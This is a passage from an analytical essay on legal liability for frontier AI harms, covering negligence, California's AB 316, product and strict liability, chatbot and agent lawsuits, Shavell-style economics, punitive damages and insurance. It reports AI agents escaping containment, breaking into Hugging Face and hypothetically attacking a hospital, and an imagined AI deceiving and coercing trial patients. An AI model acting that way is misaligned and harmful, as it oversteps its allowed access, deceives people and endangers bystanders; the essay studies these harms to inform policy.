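A false statement can be the basis for separate claims. Suppose the developer had announced that the model passed the test that was never run. An ordinary fraud claim would fail because it requires that the patients themselves relied on the announcement, and they did not. But some courts, including California's, allow claims by people who are physically injured because someone else relied on a careless false statement. In those courts, the patients could sue if the billing company bought the agent because of the announcement.

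Customers and state officials can also use consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company violated the state's ban on deceptive trade practices by misrepresenting ChatGPT. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff who lost money because of an unlawful business practice can seek an injunction and the return of money paid, but not damages. California courts have let plaintiffs base such claims on statutes that give them no right to sue, so a customer misled by a false safety claim could try to base one on SB 53.

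### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The developer and the billing company therefore cannot defend against the patients' claim by saying that the agent alone decided to attack the hospital.

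The law was largely a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this defence had worked. Air Canada had tried a similar defence after its website chatbot promised a passenger a nonexistent discount. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him $812.02.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would bar any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted version expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The developer in the hospital example could still argue that nobody could have predicted the attack. That is close to arguing that the AI acted on its own, so whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how strictly judges separate the two arguments. The developer's own framework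 weakens that defence, because in it the company promised to test for this behaviour.

AB 316 probably also stops a jury from assigning part of the blame to the agent, since software is neither a person nor an entity. This matters for pain and suffering damages, because each defendant pays only its own share of them. But the victims still have to prove every element of their claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

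### Product liability

Product liability lets victims sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. It covers bystanders as well as buyers. The patients would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective when the developer released it, and that the defect injured them.

Courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods, but this is changing. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the chatbot app Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects her ruling with earlier decisions on social media, in which courts looked at what the software does rather than whether software as a whole is a product.

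This distinction favours the hospital patients. Their complaint is about commands that switched off machines, not about ideas. The developer would have a better argument if it had supplied only the underlying model, and the billing company or another firm had built the agent around it. The model would then be a component, like an engine in someone else's boat. A component's maker is generally liable if the component itself is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product.

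The patients would probably allege a design defect. In California, a design is defective if the agent was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the patients show that the design caused their injuries, the developer has to justify the design. This helps the patients when the developer holds nearly all the technical evidence. The patients might propose a version that asks a human for permission before it enters any new network. The developer would reply that constant requests for permission would make the agent useless, and that the skills it used in the attack also help defenders find weaknesses.

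Plaintiffs could also claim that the developer failed to warn the billing company of the model's known tendency to break into systems. A manufacturing defect claim, where one item differs from its intended design, fits AI badly because every copy of a model is the same.

Product liability does not normally cover harm from a product that its maker never put on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. Victims of a similar escape would probably have to prove negligence, even if the unreleased model was far more dangerous than anything on sale.

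### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability also applies to a few activities that remain very dangerous even when people do them carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. In 1948 California's supreme court applied the rule to a pest controller whose cyanide gas spread through a building and injured a worker in its pharmacy. Under a common modern test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm despite reasonable care.

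An essay in Noema argues that courts should apply the same rule to building powerful AI systems that nobody understands as they do to blasting or keeping wild animals. The hospital patients would then not have to show that the skipped test mattered or that any test would have found the problem. They would only have to prove that the developer's activity caused the attack and that the attack was the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous.

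The developer would answer that more than a billion people use AI, mostly without harm. The patients could describe the activity more narrowly as training and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. But they would still need to show that serious danger remains even with reasonable care. The skipped test makes that harder, because if it would have prevented the accident, reasonable care would have been enough. They can plead both negligence and strict liability, but evidence for one will often weaken the other.

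Courts have added few new activities to the list of those subject to strict liability, so a strict liability claim against an AI developer is unlikely to succeed. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for AI, but he accepted in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law requires victims to prove negligence and that changing this "will require action".

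### What courts have decided about chatbots

Judge Conway's ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major test of tort claims against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

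Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). She also kept Google in the case, as an alleged component supplier and as a company that might have aided Character.AI's misconduct. On negligence, she accepted that releasing the app could create a duty of care because the danger was foreseeable.

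The ruling was preliminary. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether she could win if they were, as The Dispatch explains. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this one may offer "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death.

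As in the hospital case, the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* must prove that the missing safety work would have prevented the harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They brought product liability and negligence claims, and alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google launch. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

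Many more suits followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Judges can learn a good deal from these suits about harm to someone who has been talking to a chatbot for months, but mass harm raises different problems. The hospital patients never used the agent, so their claims depend on a duty that extends to strangers. A chatbot company can argue that a suicide has many causes, whereas network logs might show which command stopped a ventilator, to the second. None of the chatbot rulings helps a court decide how to treat billions of dollars in lost data.

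### Suits over the agent attacks

The facts of the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are closer to those of the hospital accident, but so far the suits seek court orders and penalties instead of compensation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group alleges unfair business practices and violations of the state's computer-access law, and wants an injunction against further break-ins. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

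The group needs that allegation because the computer-access law covers people who act knowingly, and a company that failed to notice its agents may only have been careless. The hospital patients could avoid this problem by suing for negligence. OpenAI may also challenge the group's right to sue, because the injury the group claims is having to divert work to the incident. A dismissal on that ground would not affect whether injured patients could sue.

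The attorney general's November complaint addresses foreseeability more directly. It alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The California Department of Justice also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. If the state proves this, later victims could use the evidence to show that the company had ample warning. Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

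### The November suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

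Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements would help the hospital patients rebut a claim that nobody could have foreseen serious harm. They are much weaker evidence that a particular company was careless with a particular model, and a court may not want to punish executives for speaking frankly about risk.

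Public nuisance suits against the makers of dangerous products have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids and refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. The nonprofits are asking for more than the California plaintiffs won. They want a judge to halt research at five companies, largely to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

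That is a lot to ask, and no court had ruled on the request when Bot Mutiny reported the filing on 13 November. But it addresses a limit of damages suits, which can begin only after someone is hurt. Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards.

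## The economics of safety rules and liability

The standard economic comparison of safety rules and liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) proposed four tests for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier developers, the tests mostly favour liability for accidents small enough for them to pay for, but favour safety rules for the catastrophes the state AI laws address.

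### Shavell's four tests

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that creates the risk, so it works best when that party understands the risk better than officials do. A man felling a tree in his garden knows much more than any agency about whether it could hit his neighbour's garage. A frontier developer has the test results, the training logs and sole access to its unreleased models, so liability is the better choice on this criterion.

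However, the developer's advantage in knowing the risks is limited. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. If the companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care even though they are liable for the harm. A government may know from its intelligence services which groups are trying to make a pathogen, and a state that receives incident reports from every developer can see failures that each hides from its rivals. Developers also don't always know what their own models are doing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

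Safety rules have an advantage over liability for the largest accidents because the company responsible may be unable to pay the damages. Once damages would bankrupt a company, Weil wrote in Noema, it has "no further reason to care" about causing even more harm. The size threshold in the state laws is $500 million in annual revenue, but property damage counts as a catastrophe only above $1 billion, so a developer just over the threshold might be unable to pay for one. Google's parent company could pay for a much larger accident, but a pandemic could cost more than any company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, reports strong evidence from pollution cases that limited assets weaken the effect of liability.

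A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the type of accident. Network logs can connect an AI agent to a hospital shutdown, but nobody may ever learn that a model helped someone make a pathogen, especially if that person ran the model on their own computer. Courts could correct for this by raising damages. If only a fraction *q* of harms leads to payment, setting damages at 1/*q* times the harm restores the incentive to take care (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). If *q* is 40%, damages would be 2.5 times the harm. This does not work in a catastrophe, because raising damages from $100 billion to $250 billion has no effect on a company that cannot pay the first amount.

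Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas courts examine a company's conduct only after someone is hurt. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this advantage is built into negligence law. Lawsuits themselves are expensive, however. Estimates that Shavell cites in his 2008 article put the legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The difference in running costs matters little for frontier AI, because the state laws cover so few companies. If eight developers each paid $2 million for a yearly audit, the total would be $16 million a year.

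Shavell thought that practice roughly followed his tests. People rely mainly on liability for everyday accidents, such as a falling tree, and add regulation for dangers such as nuclear accidents and drugs with harmful side effects. Most risky activities are subject to both, and a company that follows the rules can generally still be sued. An AI catastrophe would resemble a nuclear accident on the tests of whether the responsible party could pay for the harm and whether it would be sued. Nuclear operators have to meet detailed safety standards, but none of the enacted state AI laws contains any.

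### How limited assets change a developer's choice

Shavell's formal model combines the chance of a lawsuit and the ability to pay. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

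A company with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*, and it pays only if victims sue and win, which happens with probability *q*. It therefore minimises a different sum:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

The last term means the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and is about to release a model that could cause $100 billion of harm. The developer can take no care, basic care or full care. The table gives the total cost to society and to the developer, in millions of dollars.

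| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Society's total | Developer's total if it always pays | Developer's total if it pays 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 200 | **80** |
| Basic | 50 | 0.5% | 550 | **150** | 90 |
| Full | 200 | 0.3% | **500** | 260 | 224 |

Full care is best for society because moving up from basic care costs another $150 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm. But the developer's own expected loss falls by only 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million, so the developer stops at basic care. If only 40% of harms end in payment, even basic care is a bad investment for the developer, because it costs $50 million and reduces expected damages by $40 million.

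The developer would choose full care only if it expected to pay at least $75 billion after an accident. Even a company that could pay the entire $100 billion would take less than full care unless it thought victims had at least a 75% chance of recovering their losses.

These probabilities are invented, and the model ignores every motive except money. What counts as a developer's assets is also unclear. A company that investors value at $500 billion has far more to lose in bankruptcy than its cash and computers, because its owners would also lose its future profits. If those profits count, $20 billion is much too low for the leading developers. But a catastrophe caused by a company's own model could destroy most of that value before victims collected anything.

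### When a safety standard helps

If the law required full care and the state could enforce it, the developer would spend the $200 million regardless of its assets. The total cost to society would fall from $550 million to $500 million, or from $1,000 million to $500 million if the developer would otherwise have taken no care.

To deter a violation, the expected penalty must exceed what the developer saves by breaking the rule. If the developer always pays for harm, it saves $110 million by dropping from full to basic care. If it pays 40% of the time, it saves $144 million by dropping from full care to none. SB 53's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, so even a well-chosen standard with those penalties would change very little here.

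A lower standard can still be worthwhile. Requiring basic care saves society $450 million if the developer would otherwise take none, though it has no effect if the developer already takes basic care.

A rule can also require the wrong precaution. Suppose a law requires $100 million of tests that lower the chance of an accident only from 1% to 0.9%. A developer that would otherwise have done nothing now spends $100 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm, so society gains nothing. A rule that is too strict can be worse than no rule. If it required $600 million of precautions that reduced the risk to 0.2%, precautions and expected harm would total $800 million, compared with $550 million when the developer chose basic care for itself.

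Shavell was mainly concerned that a regulator usually has to set the same standard for companies that create different risks. Suppose another developer's model could cause at most $20 billion of harm. The total costs to society at the three levels of care are then $200 million, $150 million and $260 million, so basic care is best, and a rule requiring full care wastes $110 million. If the regulator can't tell the two models apart, any single standard will be wrong for at least one of them.

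His numerical example shows how much the best policy depends on the strength of liability. Each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best uniform standard required each party to spend $86.12 on care. When each party had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone worked better than that standard. Using both worked better still, with a required minimum of $70, because the threat of damages made most parties spend more than that. When assets were $60,000 and the chance of suit was 50%, the best standard returned to $86.12 and liability added nothing.

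The hypothetical AI developer is in a worse position than any of these parties, with assets worth a fifth of the possible harm and a 40% chance of paying. For a catastrophe of that size, Shavell's model therefore favours using a safety standard alone. But the model assumes that the regulator can choose a sensible standard. If the law sets none, even imperfect liability is valuable, because a developer that expects to pay nothing will take no care, and expecting to lose its $20 billion would lead it to take at least basic care.

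### Using a standard and negligence together

Shavell's case for combining the two systems depends on companies that can't pay or might escape suit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason that applies even to companies that always pay when a court finds them negligent. These companies still don't know in advance how much care the court will demand.

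Suppose a developer's model carries $100 million of expected harm, and the developer sees a 50% chance that a court would call its testing careless. The developer's expected damages are then $50 million. Another $10 million of testing would prevent $12 million of harm, so society would gain from it.

If the developer has only a vague idea of what a court would require, the extra testing might reduce its chance of losing from 50% to 48%. Its expected damages would fall by about $8 million, to $42 million. The testing costs $10 million, so the developer won't do it. If the developer has a fairly precise idea of the legal standard, the same testing might take it safely past the standard, reducing its chance of losing to 10% and its expected damages by about $41 million. It would then pay for the testing even if the testing prevented no harm.

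Great uncertainty about the legal standard leads people to take too little care, and slight uncertainty leads them to take too much. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as one of slight uncertainty. Frontier AI, like genetic engineering, currently involves great uncertainty, because no court has ruled on what testing a careful developer would do before releasing a model.

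A mandatory minimum makes companies more careful in both situations, because they know no court will accept less. This helps if they were taking too little care, but makes the problem worse if they were taking too much. Where a minimum does help, the best one is lower than the level of care society wants, since negligence law pushes companies above the minimum. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument by adding an assumption they describe as mild.

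In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, Massimo D'Antoni and Avraham Tabbach give another reason to use the two together. They show that negligence liability alone works badly when money cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury, and potential victims can influence how exposed they are to the danger. Their result applies better to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot than to a hospital patient, who can do very little to avoid a rogue agent.

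The advice to set a low minimum does not apply to catastrophes. Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model, but it stops liability from pushing a company to take more than the minimum care. In the example with $20 billion in assets, a developer required to take basic care would do no more than that. Lawmakers would have to set the minimum close to full care or make sure the developer could pay damages, for instance by requiring insurance.

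Under the enacted state laws, the closest thing to a minimum safety standard is what a developer promises in its own framework. A high minimum is most needed for developers that expect to escape liability, but they also have the strongest financial reason to promise little.

### Strict liability and the harm that remains

Even full care leaves some risk, and negligence law lets a careful company ignore it. For example, a model might earn its developer $400 million before safety costs, or $200 million after the developer spends $200 million on full care. If a 0.3% chance of a $100 billion accident remains, the expected harm is $300 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for an accident because it had taken full care, so it would release the model even though the expected harm exceeds the profit. Under strict liability, it would not release the model, provided it could pay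 for the harm in full.

Negligence law examines how carefully a company does something, but usually not whether it should do it so often or at all. Economists call this a problem of activity levels. Shavell (2008) notes that the problem extends to any decision courts find hard to judge, such as those about research and development. A court can judge whether a developer tested its model properly much more easily than whether it should have trained such a powerful model.

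Strict liability can deter worthwhile activities when other people receive part of the benefit. Suppose customers would gain $500 million from the model beyond what they pay for it. Releasing it would then benefit society by $400 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would still refuse, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence largely because it allows courts to consider such benefits.

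The benefits that developers don't capture are probably large, because so many people use AI. That is a good argument for a negligence rule in everyday cases. The argument is weaker if a few months of extra safety work would prevent a catastrophe, because customers would still get most of the benefits, only later.

Strict liability may also be an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell points out that ordinary accident insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the main justification for liability must be that it prevents harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

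### Weil's punitive damages for smaller cases

Strict liability does not solve the problem of catastrophes that no developer could pay for. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would use them to charge a developer for the catastrophe it risked, whether or not it acted with malice.

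In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The patients can sue for ordinary compensation. But the case also shows that the developer released a system willing to deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system with the same fault might have caused a catastrophe. If training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy, divided among the related smaller cases.

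Each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, would be:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *N* is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for.
- *CP* is the harm to this plaintiff, and *CT* is the total harm for which the developer can compensate people.
- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
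- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the harms for which the developer can pay.

The developer with $20 billion in assets could not pay $80 billion of a $100 billion loss. At basic care the chance of an accident is 0.5%, so *N*, the expected loss it could not pay, is $400 million. Suppose its model has done $50 million of smaller harm and one plaintiff suffered $5 million, or a tenth, of it. Precautions that halve this plaintiff's kind of injury would reduce the catastrophic risk by 30%, so *EP* is 0.6 (30% ÷ 50%), while the average is 0.4. The plaintiff receives $400 million × 0.1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.4), or $60 million, in addition to the $5 million in compensation.

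If courts applied the formula accurately, the developer would expect to pay $800 million in punitive damages with no care, $400 million with basic care and $240 million with full care. Adding these to the developer's totals when it always pays gives $1,000 million, $550 million and $500 million, the same as society's. The developer would therefore choose full care. (This leaves aside compensation for the smaller harms themselves.)

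#### Rare warning cases

The calculation assumes that smaller cases will happen. Weil suggests that courts could base *CT* on the harm the system has actually done. If there is only a 10% chance that the model causes any smaller harm before a catastrophe, the expected cost of the $400 million award would then be $40 million, and the developer would go back to basic care. Courts could instead multiply the award by ten, to $4 billion, to make up for the cases that never arise. At a 1% chance, though, they would have to award $40 billion, twice the developer's assets, and bankruptcy would again limit what it paid.

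Trout (2024) makes the same objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a proposal for government insurance, arguing that smaller harms related to catastrophes might be hard to find. Weil has conceded that liability is unlikely to deter developers enough if catastrophes come without near misses.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that near misses involving AI agents that escape control are not rare. But a near miss leads to punitive damages only if someone suffers a loss and sues for it, and the main lawsuits over those break-ins do not seek compensation. Warning cases involving pathogens could be much rarer, because a model that gives a terrorist nine of the ten steps needed to make a weapon may injure nobody.

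A developer could also respond by preventing the smaller cases without reducing the larger danger. It might, for example, train its agents to avoid targets whose owners are likely to sue but leave them just as able to attack a power grid. Weil acknowledges this risk and says the formula should therefore put heavy weight on the connection between the injury and the catastrophe. That would reduce the reward for cosmetic fixes, if courts could measure the connection.

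#### Constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court has ruled that constitutional due process limits punitive damages. In 2003 it rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be valid. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The $60 million award in the example is 12 times the compensation, and all of it is based on a catastrophe that has not happened and would mostly hurt people outside the lawsuit.

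Trout calls Weil's proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that would require "a major doctrinal shift" across all of tort law. A state legislature could authorise such awards by statute, which would help with state rules that require malice, but the statute could not override the Constitution. Constitutional limits are probably the most serious practical obstacle, because courts could reduce the awards even if everyone agreed on the economics.

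#### Juries and remote risks

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert puts the risk of an $80 billion loss at 0.01% and another at 1%, the expected harm, *N*, is $8 million or $800 million. Weil proposes that specialists test a model for each way it could cause a catastrophe, checking first whether it is able to and then whether it would. The sum of the expected harms would give a lower limit for *N*. The jury would have to judge the risk based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model.

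Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. The resulting signal might be so unclear that developers would find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions.

Juries would not have to be exactly right, because in the example the developer chooses full care as long as it expects awards of at least 69% of the correct amount. Even if different juries made large errors in both directions, a company that cares about its average cost would still have roughly the right incentive. Consistent errors would do more damage. If juries always set *N* at a tenth of its true value, the developer would stay at basic care. If they always set it ten times too high, a useful model might not be released.

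Weil still regards liability as the best foundation for AI policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he answered three writers, including Ramakrishnan, who saw it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. He argued that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers creating risks for other people. In a later talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan concluded in 2026 that liability alone is inadequate and that advance regulation is "urgently required", partly because he fears that liability discourages developers from investigating risks.

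The four tests support Ramakrishnan's view on catastrophes. Weil's scheme could still add a useful incentive to prevent accidents involving AI agents that escape control, because smaller accidents of this kind are common enough to reach court. It would do much less to prevent accidents involving pathogens, because one of the first cases could be the catastrophe.

### Does liability discourage innovation?

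The strongest evidence that liability can discourage useful products comes from medical implants. Around 1990, patients whose jaw implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. The implants' maker had gone bankrupt, and DuPont was the richest remaining target. It won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

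In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used this episode as a natural experiment, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after suppliers' liability risk jumped. If both groups had been following similar trends, the difference afterwards shows the effect of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the other devices. Patents for the polymers themselves did not fall significantly.

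Frontier developers resemble the polymer suppliers in that thousands of other companies build products on their models. A developer that earns $50,000 a year from a medical start-up might cut it off if the start-up's product could lead to a $50 million claim. A rule aimed at the developer would then hurt the start-up most. But a frontier developer cannot abandon all of its customers, because selling access to models is its business, whereas DuPont could abandon implant makers at almost no cost because they bought a tiny share of its output.

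The implant case is also evidence about one kind of liability, where a supplier pays for defects in someone else's product. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from this liability but left the makers of implants liable. Lawmakers could similarly distinguish a developer whose customer misuses a sound model from one whose own agent attacks a hospital.

A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* by Galasso and Luo, found a more limited effect. It combined data on lawsuits against leading medical device companies with data on the products they launched. Companies that were sued introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies in the same category of device. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not slow their patenting, a measure of their inventive activity.

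Patients are better off when lawsuits keep a dangerous implant off the market, so fewer launches are not always a loss. A count of new products can't show how often that happens, and neither study measured whether the missing products would have done more good than harm. The studies do show that heavy liability can reduce innovation, and that the effect depends greatly on who is liable and for what.

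Dean Ball, a prominent critic of AI liability, accepts it in some cases. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether courts should govern how companies develop frontier models, and focuses mainly on developers paying for harm that their customers cause. More than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Ball wrote that he would not object to liability if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people online.

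*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses that serve the public, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agencies lose money and reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, but the developer's training benefits every agency, while an agency's training benefits only itself.

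Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't reward it for the full value of a safer model. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The results are similar when Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents instead, partly because a developer that has to pay for accidents can negotiate a higher access fee with the agencies.

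In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one developer and one business customer, a weak safety rule can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't rely heavily on either result when deciding how strict to make a rule.

Tsoy's model covers common, low-impact errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Its travel agencies pay for safety because their own customers punish them for accidents. But competition for customers gives an agency no comparable reason to protect patients in a hospital that its AI agent attacks, because those patients are not its customers.

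## Ability to pay, insurance and liability caps

If a frontier model caused $100 billion of harm and a court held its developer liable, victims would collect from the developer's insurance and assets. They would bear the rest of the loss unless a government chose to help.

### What a developer could pay

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI is still private and is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest in an earlier plan fell short (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

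Cash is a better guide than valuation to whether either company could pay $100 billion, though on paper both could. If the accident cut Anthropic's value by 90%, to $150 billion, the company would have to sell two-thirds of itself to raise the money, and few investors would want to buy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives the total from the November share sales before expenses, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders.

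Victims would also compete with other creditors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $750 billion of computing commitments, some with minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing one obligation could put it in default on others. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral generally come first, and accident victims share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $60 billion remained for victims owed $100 billion and suppliers owed $200 billion, each group would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $20 billion.

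Google's parent, Alphabet, is better able to pay, with a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. But a parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiaries' debts, so a large group could limit how much victims can collect by keeping its AI business in a separate subsidiary.

Insurance would add very little. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, people familiar with the policy told the Financial Times (Criddle and Harris, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, 2025). That is 0.3% of $100 billion, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that even the $300 million figure is disputed. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company told investors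 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

### Insurers pull back

In late 2025 the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. An insurer that receives permission may still choose not to use the exclusion. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, refused to insure large language models and called their outputs "a black box" (Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*).

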